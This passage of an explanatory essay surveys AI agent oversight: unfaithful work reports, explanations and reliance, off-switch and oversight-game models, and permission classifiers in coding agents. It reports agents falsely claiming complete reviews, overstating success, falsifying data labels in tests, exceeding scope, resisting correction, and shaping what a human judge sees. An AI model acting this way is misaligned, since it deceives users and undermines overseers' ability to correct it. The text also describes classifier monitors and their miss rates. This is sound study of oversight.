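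The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 5 either admitted an incomplete review (41% of the time) or falsely claimed a complete one. Grok-4.6 rarely made the false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. The researchers had also planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. A reader who trusted the claim would therefore have been misled about both how much the agent had read and how well it had checked for defects.

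Reviewing every file is an unusually exhaustive task, so agents might make fewer false claims about other work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of these, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. Some of these reports may contain no false claims, since a claim the records don't support can still be true.

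Yang and colleagues also examined what kinds of claim go wrong, using cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated its success. One agent said that its change would create some missing database tables before the program needed them. It did make the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures leave out the cases nobody noticed, which may do more harm.

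Software can catch many of these claims by comparing a report with the log behind it. Yang and colleagues built a detector around the patterns they had found, and it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

Agents' reports about their work show some sign of becoming more accurate. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend may not last, because OpenAI's later models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles.

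Neither group's figures require a judgement about intent. When an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, its record shows that the claim is false, but the agent may be producing the usual ending of a review without checking. The clearest evidence of something more deliberate comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and whose results OpenAI published with its own. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34.

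So the falsification seems to have depended on what it would achieve, as one would expect if it were deliberate. But the added explanation might just have made the model more careful about accuracy. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably in a test.

### When explanations make people accept more of everything

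Even an accurate explanation can do harm if it makes readers less critical. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance, and half were wrong. They varied whether each answer included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

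| Theta's response | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that protection against wrong answers. Overall, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Agreement with wrong answers was also lower when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), though that comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, which arose by accident.

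Whether such explanations are worth having depends on how bad the mistakes are. The explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4.6. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and people react the same way, they would accept about 10 more correct proposals and 0.2 more wrong ones out of every 100. The explanations are then worth having unless accepting a wrong proposal is more than 45 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Accepting a poor restaurant suggestion surely isn't, but deleting a colleague's unfinished work could easily be that much worse than having to ask the agent to try again.

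Explanations don't always have this effect. In an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised the rate at which people recovered from wrong predictions from 27.5% to 47.5%. One plausible reason is that LSAT questions test reasoning about a text on the page, so a reader can follow the explanation and find the mistake. Someone who doesn't know how much water lungs contain would have to look it up to check an explanation of it. If this is right, an agent's explanation should help most when it points to something the user can inspect, such as the date of the last change to each branch.

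*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways designers have tried to reduce over-reliance. The first is to get people to consider the evidence for themselves. Cognitive forcing, for example, can ask people for their own answer before they see the system's, while evaluative AI gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one. The second is to use better explanations to help people understand how reliable the system is. Before showing its list of 14 branches to delete, a coding agent could use cognitive forcing by asking the developer how many should be deleted. A developer who expected six would want to know about the other eight. Cognitive forcing takes time and effort, so it is better suited to a few irreversible steps than to every command.

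People can save effort by ignoring links to sources, but the links then help them less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

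### Should people judge agents by actions alone?

All this makes a strong case for ignoring what agents say. A log shows which files an agent opened, and a persuasive explanation can't change that record. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ignores the agent's own prose for a similar reason. OpenAI also finds that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning.

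But actions can come too late, and some don't reveal what is wrong. If an agent does poorly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, even though reasoning is often incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning only has to be correlated with misbehaviour to be useful, even if it doesn't faithfully record everything that influenced the model.

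An agent's reasoning can also show which fault needs fixing. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated security exercises, Astra often considered its scope in its reasoning and then went beyond it. Its actions alone would look the same if it had misunderstood its scope, which clearer instructions might fix. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it's unclear how it would have acted in a real situation.

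The two kinds of evidence are easier to combine if incriminating reasoning counts for much more than innocent reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. Its reasoning looks incriminating for 60% of the harmful actions and, by accident, for 1% of the harmless ones. An action with incriminating reasoning then has a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.99), or about 38%, chance of being harmful. An action with innocent reasoning still has a 0.4% chance, compared with 1% before anyone read the reasoning. If the agent becomes less candid and incriminates itself for only 25% of harmful actions, these probabilities become 20% and 0.8%, so incriminating reasoning is still a useful warning but innocent reasoning gives almost no reassurance.

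A supervisor could therefore use an agent's stated reasons to block an action that otherwise looks fine, but not to approve one that looks dangerous. For the branches, that means approving the actual list that the delete command will use, and checking the agent's explanation for signs of trouble. The rule depends on models continuing to write down incriminating reasoning, so developers who penalise such reasoning in training could lose the warning without changing the behaviour.

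## When is it worth stopping to ask a person?

Someone who checks the exact list of branches before an agent deletes them may save a colleague's work. But if the agent asks a person about every command, that person might as well do the job alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed that an agent should act, ask or do nothing, depending on which has the highest expected value for the user.

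Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that helped people turn emails into calendar appointments. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want an appointment, using patterns from about 1,000 earlier messages. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted one, or filled one in for her to correct.

The same reasoning works for the branches. Suppose that deleting them brings a gain of *G* = 10 if nobody needs them and a loss of *L* = 60 if somebody does, while doing nothing is worth 0. These numbers and the others in this example are only illustrative. If *p* is the probability of the loss, deleting is worth

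(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

With *p* = 10%, this comes to 9 − 6 = 3, so deleting is better than doing nothing. The two are equally good when *p* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), or 14.3%. If *p* is higher, the agent should leave the branches alone.

The value of asking usually falls between that of acting and that of doing nothing. As Horvitz points out, a needless question typically does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking about a wanted action is worth a little less than doing it. The agent should therefore ask when it is unsure whether the user wants the action. If it is confident enough that she does, it should act, and if it is confident enough that she doesn't, it should neither act nor ask.

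The ends of this range depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help is more disruptive when she is deep in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts. If she is in a hurry, missing out on help is worse, so it should act at a lower probability. Users could also set the values or the two thresholds themselves.

Sometimes a smaller action is better than any of the three. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a coding agent could delete only the branches whose changes are already in the main code, and ask about the others.

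### What a perfect judge adds

An agent that only wants to finish its task has a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it anyway. In the game, a robot can act directly, tell a human what it plans and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the human can let it continue or switch it off.

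Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. The robot tries to maximize *U* but is uncertain of its value. The human knows *U* and, if rational, allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative.

A robot that decides alone gets whichever is better on average, acting or switching off. This is max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If it waits, the human replaces every negative *U* with 0, so the average becomes E[max(*U*, 0)]. The value of deferring to the human is the difference:

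E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide can't be negative. In every case, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good, because the human's decision gives it information about which is true.

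In the branch example, a perfect and free judge approves the 90% of deletions that are harmless and stops the rest. Asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 3 for acting, so it adds 6. This is the expected loss the judge prevents, *p* × *L*. When *p* is above 14.3%, the agent would do nothing if it couldn't ask, so asking adds the gains from harmless deletions, (1 − *p*) × *G*. The gain from asking is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is highest, at about 8.6, when *p* is 14.3%. Asking therefore helps most when acting and doing nothing have the same expected value, and less when the action is almost certainly harmful.

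The result depends on the human's decision reflecting what the action is worth. If a random event such as a lightning strike decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would give it a mixture of acting and not acting, which can never beat choosing the better of the two. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it treats being stopped as evidence that the action was bad.

### When answers cost time and can be wrong

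Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car shouldn't give the toddler a big red off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't know when to press the switch. Adults reviewing an agent's work are better judges than a toddler, but they also make mistakes, and asking them takes up their time.

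Three more quantities can describe such a judge. Let *c* be the cost of the interruption, *d* the detection rate (the share of harmful actions the judge stops) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions the judge stops). Asking is then worth

(1 − *p*) × *G* × (1 − *f*) − *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) − *c*.

The first term is the gain from harmless actions that the judge approves, and the second is the loss from harmful ones that slip through. If we subtract the value of acting, we are left with *p* × *L* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *G* × *f* − *c*. In other words, asking prevents some losses but gives up some gains and costs an interruption. This is positive, so asking beats acting, when

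*p* > (*c* + *Gf*)/(*Ld* + *Gf*).

Doing nothing is worth 0, so asking beats it when the value of asking is positive. Rearranged, that condition is

*p* < (*G*(1 − *f*) − *c*)/(*G*(1 − *f*) + *L*(1 − *d*)).

These are the two thresholds for this example. The lower one is the intervention threshold, the level of risk at which the decision passes from the agent to a person. The table shows how both depend on the judge.

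| Judge | *d* | *f* | *c* | Value of asking at *p* = 10% | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and free | 100% | 0% | 0 | 9.0 | 0% and 100% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 8.0 | 1.7% and 90% |
| Good | 90% | 3% | 1 | 7.1 | 2.4% and 55% |
| Middling | 50% | 3% | 1 | 4.7 | 4.3% and 22% |
| Poor | 14% | 3% | 1 | 2.6 | no range |

If deleting the branches has a 10% chance of doing harm, the agent should ask the good judge first. With the poor judge, it should delete them without asking, because deleting is worth 3 and asking is worth only 2.6. The poor judge is not worth asking at any level of risk, so the agent should act when the chance of harm is below 14.3% and refrain when it is above.

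We can work out how good a judge has to be by looking at the point where the agent is undecided, since asking helps most there. Asking is worthwhile at some level of risk only if

*d* − *f* > *c* × (*G* + *L*)/(*G* × *L*).

Here the right-hand side is 70/600, or 11.7%, so a judge with a false-alarm rate of 3% has to catch more than 14.7% of harmful actions. If asking were free, any judge who stopped harmful actions more often than harmless ones would be worth asking at some level of risk.

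Higher stakes do little to make a poor judge worth asking. If the possible loss were ten times as large, the agent should ask a poor judge only when *p* was between about 1.5% and 1.7%. Above that range the agent should do nothing, because the judge would probably miss a problem and the loss would be too large to risk.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human would allow 73% of the harmless deletions but only about 0.25% of the harmful ones. Asking would then be worth 6.6, before subtracting anything for the interruption. This model is optimistic about harmful actions because it assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the consequences are serious. That is reasonable if the person can see how much harm an action would do, but a command that deletes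 a colleague's work can look just like a harmless one.

The thresholds also depend on the agent's estimate of *p*. With the good judge, an agent that puts a 10% risk at 1% acts instead of asking and loses 4.1 on average. An agent that puts a 1% risk at 10% asks a needless question and loses only about 0.8. So in this example it is better to err towards too much doubt, but only up to a point, because an agent that put the same 1% risk above 55% would do nothing and lose 9.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for designers, finding that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and one with too little confidence doesn't get much done.

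### An agent that is sure of the wrong goal

An agent asks a person only if it calculates that it should, and that calculation may be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a robot that can take either a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do.

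In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign in the robot's reward function, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. The robot then prefers the risky action in either case, and nothing the human says can change its choice. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss to the human of 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in a game, so her expected reward is negative whatever orders she gives.

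Giving the human an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey. The robot treats her order as evidence about what she wants, but it believes the risky action is best whatever she wants, so the order doesn't change its decision. A branch agent that was certain nobody needed the branches would have the same problem. With *p* = 0 and the good judge, it would value acting at 10 and asking at 8.7, so it would never ask, even though the answer could have revealed its mistake.

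Carey's first remedy is to build the robot so that it shuts down when told to, whatever it calculates. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her, which raises her expected reward to 0.9. But the losses return if the robot finds a way to avoid situations where she can give the shutdown order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down is better, but fails if the robot benefits even slightly from avoiding the off switch.

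For today's software agents, the practical version of built-in obedience is a fixed rule outside the model, such as requiring approval for every deletion on a shared server. Under such a rule, the agent will sometimes ask needlessly. On the figures above, the rule breaks even when about 15% of the deletions that the agent considers safe actually carry a 10% risk and the rest carry a 1% risk. Someone still has to choose which actions the rule covers, and the agent must not be able to get the same result another way. But the rule's coverage and possible workarounds are easier to check than everything the agent believes about its user.

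Even an agent with a correct model may stop asking if it can learn what people want in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, use that source and then decide for itself. Watching the person is an obvious source, but it has limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is the best choice under two different goals, seeing her take it can't make the robot certain of her true goal, however rational the robot assumes she is.

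For example, a developer might delete an old branch from her own machine because she wants to tidy only that machine or the shared server as well. Deleting the local branch is the single best first step under the first goal, but one of two equally good first steps under the second. If the agent initially thinks the two goals are equally likely, seeing her delete it raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to 67%. Asking "Do you want to tidy the server too?" would tell the agent which goal she has.

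### When the agent and the person know different things

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that even a robot that wants exactly what the human wants may do best not to wait for her decision.

One of their examples is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent doesn't. The agent has a piece of code that will delete the files, and only it knows whether the code is meant for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and this is what running the code is worth:

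| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (does nothing) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she is on version 1.0 and approve if she is on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent instead runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little harm and the human never refuses it by mistake.

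If they could tell each other what they knew, they would run the code only when the versions matched, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, or can learn it from a message, that side can make every decision without loss. This is a reason for agents to include the relevant facts in their questions. An agent that asks only "Delete the files?" gets a worse decision than one that adds "This code is for version 2.0".

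An agent doesn't always ask more when the human has more information. In a second version of the example, the human at first knows only whether her system is version 1 or version 2, and the best policy is for the agent always to ask. When she also learns whether version 1 is 1.0 or 1.1, the best policy is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33. This is partly because the human can learn from being asked. If the agent asks only when it has one kind of code, she can tell which kind it has.

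The agent in these examples asks less because that serves the human better, so measuring safety by how often an agent asks can be misleading. But the examples don't show that agents should generally act alone when they know more. Garber and colleagues assume that there is only one decision, that asking takes no time or effort, and that the human is perfectly rational. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the human cares about. In the file example, she might want to approve every deletion because the files are hers.

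### Can an agent gain by influencing the answer?

The judge's detection rate, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends partly on what the agent shows. Suppose the branch agent leaves three unfinished branches out of its summary, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 14%. Asking is then worth 2.6 to the user instead of 7.1. She would have been better off if the agent had deleted the branches without asking, and she now believes that someone has checked them.

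An agent with different priorities could easily have a reason to do this. If it earns the 10 points for a finished deletion but doesn't bear the loss of 60, it prefers approval whether or not the branches matter. Requiring the agent to ask won't protect the user much, because it can ask in whichever way is most likely to get a yes. Garber and colleagues cite work by Lang and colleagues (2024) on how training models from human feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws when the people giving feedback can't see everything.

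More surprisingly, an agent with the right goal may also have a reason to influence the person's answer. According to Garber and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2024) show that an agent assisting a person can gain by interfering with what she observes. Garber and colleagues find something similar when the person ignores why the agent asked and decides using only what she already knows. In one case, giving her more information leads to worse results because it changes her answer while she still doesn't know what the agent knows, so the agent would do better to keep her less informed.

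This is a weakness of any rule that compares only expected values, and the calculation itself can't correct it. Withholding a fact may help the user if the agent is right about the situation, but if the agent is wrong, she loses her chance to correct it. The safest fix is probably to stop the agent from choosing what the user sees, which is another reason to show her the command's actual list of branches.

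### The Oversight Game

The replies so far limit what the agent may do. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) instead try to arrange the agent's incentives so that it gains from acting alone only when that is good for the person. At every step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses between "play", which carries out the action, and "ask", while the person chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The person can change or stop the action only if the layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

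Their main result has two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as either party's expected reward when that party alone changes its behaviour. The person's reward may also contain a part that depends on the agent's behaviour but isn't in the potential. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that this part doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking. That rules out, for example, a trainee who benefits from being asked because she learns from each question.

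Suppose the agent switches from asking to acting in one situation and its expected reward goes up. By the first condition, the potential goes up by the same amount. The person's reward changes by that amount plus the change in the other part, which isn't negative by the second condition. So the person can't be worse off.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two parties the same reward, but then the guarantee is almost trivial, since anything good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati therefore treat the conditions as instructions for designers. In their version, both parties lose points for unsafe actions, questions and oversight, and the designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

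They also show that if each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, switching from asking to acting can leave the person worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. That is large compared with the loss of 60 in the branch example, so over a long task the guarantee is weak unless the two rewards match very closely.

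In a first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a simulated grid and then put lava on its route. A simulated person could recognise the danger but not the best way around it, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and mostly act alone elsewhere. The agent and the simulated person learned separately from the shared reward, and violations fell from about 15% to zero.

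The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the request didn't make clear who the guests were. One copy of a language model, the agent, learned when to ask, and another played the person. On 30 tasks they hadn't trained on, averaged over ten runs, the agent asked in 99.4% of the risky situations and 3.9% of the safe ones. In one run, it asked in 19.3% of the safe ones.

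This is good evidence that an agent given clear feedback about risk can learn when to ask, but much weaker evidence about asking real people. The researchers had labelled the situations as safe or risky, and when the agent asked and the "person" oversaw, the simulation guaranteed a safe next step, so the judge was perfect in the earlier table's terms. Overman and Bayati say that tests with human overseers are still to come.

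The Oversight Game partly answers Carey's objection. A separate layer learns when to ask, so it can help even when the underlying agent is confidently wrong, like the one that headed for the lava. But if the designer forgets to list an unsafe action, neither the agent nor the person has a reason to stop it, and the person can't override an agent that doesn't ask. The game also doesn't let the agent choose how to word a question or what to show the person, so it doesn't address how an agent might influence the answer.

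### What to do when nobody answers

The person may be asleep or in a meeting when the question arrives. With the good judge, asking is worth 4.1 more than acting if the answer comes at once. If each hour of delay reduces that advantage by 0.5, the agent should ask only if it expects an answer within about eight hours. Once it has asked, it has already interrupted the person, so it should keep waiting unless it expects the answer to take more than about ten further hours. The time it has already waited matters only as a clue to how much longer the answer will take. Two hours without a reply at noon may mean the person is in a long meeting, but on a Friday evening it probably means they won't answer until Monday.

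If the agent gives up waiting, it has learned nothing about the branches, and *p* is still 10%. By the arithmetic alone, it should delete them, as it would have done without asking. But a user who has seen the question may reasonably assume that nothing will happen until she replies, so the agent has a good reason not to take an irreversible action after silence, even one it could have taken without asking. LookOut also did nothing in this situation. It waited, for longer if it inferred that the user probably wanted help or heard her say "hmmm", then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

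An agent can make a question less disruptive by choosing a better moment to ask it. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before they turned to their calendars, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. An agent can also save up its questions and ask them together. If three questions share one interruption, each accounts for a third of the disruption, and with the good judge the lower threshold falls from 2.4% to 1.2%.

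The agent can also take a decision back after handing it over. Systems with adjustable autonomy change how much they decide for themselves as they work. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that such a system needs a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a conditional sequence of steps, instead of a single choice about whether to ask. Some steps pass the decision to a person or back to the agent. Others change arrangements with the rest of the team so that waiting does less damage.

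In the branch example, the second kind of step can make asking more valuable. Suppose the branches must be deleted by this evening, and there is a 50% chance that the developer answers by then. If she doesn't, the agent deletes them, assuming she has agreed to this in advance. Asking is then worth about 4.6 with the good judge. Now suppose that if she hasn't answered by the evening, the agent can arrange with the team to postpone the deadline by a day, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. If there is an 80% chance that she answers in the extra time, asking and then postponing if necessary is worth about 6.1.

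Scerri and colleagues find the best strategy with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and how likely and how bad the results of each action are. In the example, one can start at the final deadline, work out the best choice if nobody has answered, and then go back one step at a time. They used this method in a system that helped a research group with its daily activities. The method depends on estimates of how soon people reply and how much harm delay does, which a new agent won't have.

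### Learning when to ask

An agent can improve its estimates with experience. LookOut saved a message as relevant if the user opened her calendar soon afterwards, and used such examples to update its model. It could learn even when it had done nothing, because the user's actions showed what she wanted. Carey describes a policy by Milli and colleagues (2017) in which a robot follows human orders for a set number of steps, then checks how well its model would have predicted them. This can reveal some errors in the model, but Carey warns that a system that handles only certain kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

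A coding agent that stops asking about a type of action once people almost always approve it could let harmful actions through, because approvals depend on the judge as well as on the action. If 10% of deletions are harmful, the poor judge from the table approves about 96% of all deletions. If none are harmful, the same judge approves 97%. An agent would need a very long record to tell these cases apart, and in the meantime it would probably conclude that the deletions were safe. Similarly, users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the accepted actions were harmful.

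To learn from approvals, the agent therefore needs some cases where the right answer is known independently. Its designers could check a sample of approved actions to see whether anyone lost work, or mix harmless imitations of bad requests in with the real ones. Out of 50 imitations, the good judge would stop about 45 and the poor one about 7.

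## How well can software pick the moments for human review?

By the formula in the last section, an agent should ask once the risk of an action passes a threshold, but something has to judge that risk for each action. Developers have tried three approaches: writing fixed rules for whole kinds of action, having a second model judge each action as it comes up, and training a model to predict when a particular user would step in. Products mostly combine the first two, and the third is still at the research stage.

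### Fixed rules

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent simply carries out safe actions, such as searches. It also carries out reversible actions, such as changing a file, but notifies the user, who can undo them. It must wait for approval before it deletes data, sends money or publishes anything.

With rules like these, users can learn in advance which actions will prompt a question, and nothing the agent writes can change the outcome. But the rules depend on sorting actions into the right tiers. For example, the guide puts sending an email in the middle tier, as recoverable, although an email is hard to take back once someone has read it.

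Irreversibility is the easiest test to write as a rule because it depends mostly on the action itself. Whether an action is outside the agent's scope depends on what the user asked for, and whether it affects other people depends on who else uses what it changes. Software following a rule can distinguish a remote branch from a local one, but not an abandoned branch from one a colleague still needs, so it has to ask about every remote deletion or none.

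*Building the Web for Agents* (2025) points out that a bank needs different approvals from a news page, and argues that site owners should have a central role in setting them, so that agent companies don't have to guess. Site owners know more about what their buttons do, but a shop also has a reason to want agents to ask users few questions before a purchase.

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, has "action guards" that use rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Its developers labelled every type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible because it can open a menu or pay for a pizza, so the model decides whether the user has to approve it.

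Users still disagreed about how often the system should ask for approval. Of the 12 people who tried it in Mozannar and colleagues' study, six thought that approving an item for the shopping cart was unnecessary, two found the number of approvals about right, and two preferred more than were strictly needed. Nobody was reported to object to approvals for payments. Four people wanted a third choice besides yes and no because they often wanted to change the plan.

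Rules that require approval too often may not last, because users add exceptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### How auto mode judges each action

The automatic reviewer from earlier sections is part of Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most requests for approval with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In an October update, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

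Fixed rules still come first. According to Anthropic's settings guide, rules that forbid an action or require a question apply before the classifier sees it. The other actions fall into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and whatever the user's own narrow rules allow. These actions run at once.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project. These also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
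- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Only these actions go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a few.

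Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

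When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue without waiting for a person. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. If the agent has no way to ask a user, the process ends instead. Auto mode therefore mostly replaces human review rather than picking the best moments for it, and brings in a person when the agent keeps getting blocked.

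Anthropic later looked at real users' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work. The percentages also don't cover sessions that weren't flagged.

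### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent rather than danger. For example, the classifier treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. The danger of such a command can be judged from the command itself, because it does the same damage whoever types it. Consent has to come from the user's earlier words, which people usually write before they know what the agent will propose, and two careful people could disagree about how much those words permit.

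The order of the steps probably also matters. The classifier first checks an action against its list of more than 20 block rules, then looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user intended. An action that matches a block rule can still go ahead if the user asked for it, so if the classifier reads the user's words too generously at this last step, it misses an action it should have blocked. The second stage may miss more than the first partly because its longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find something that looks like permission. Anthropic's results don't test this explanation.

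The classifier has to take the user's consent into account. Anthropic tried a version that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Rewording the classifier's instructions hasn't produced a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Anthropic's later changes mostly give the classifier better information about danger, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard work the user hasn't saved to version control. The company has also put sending code or secrets to an outside destination among the actions that the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants one of those actions has to run it personally or leave auto mode, so the question of consent remains only for other actions.

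*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous prompts. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 19.8% of the others. Among tier 3 actions, it still missed 70.3%. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were chosen to be hard and another language model, with some human checking, decided which actions had gone too far. But they are consistent with the classifier doing worst when the user's words don't settle what is allowed. The test dates from April, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's more recent changes.

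Doubt about consent is also the kind a person can best resolve. A user may not know what a command does, but they know better than any model what they meant by "clean up". When an action is clearly dangerous but it's unclear whether the user agreed to it, the agent could ask "Do you want me to overwrite this branch's history?" and get a reliable answer in a few seconds.

### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary. It works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but has no network access by default. If an action would go outside these limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

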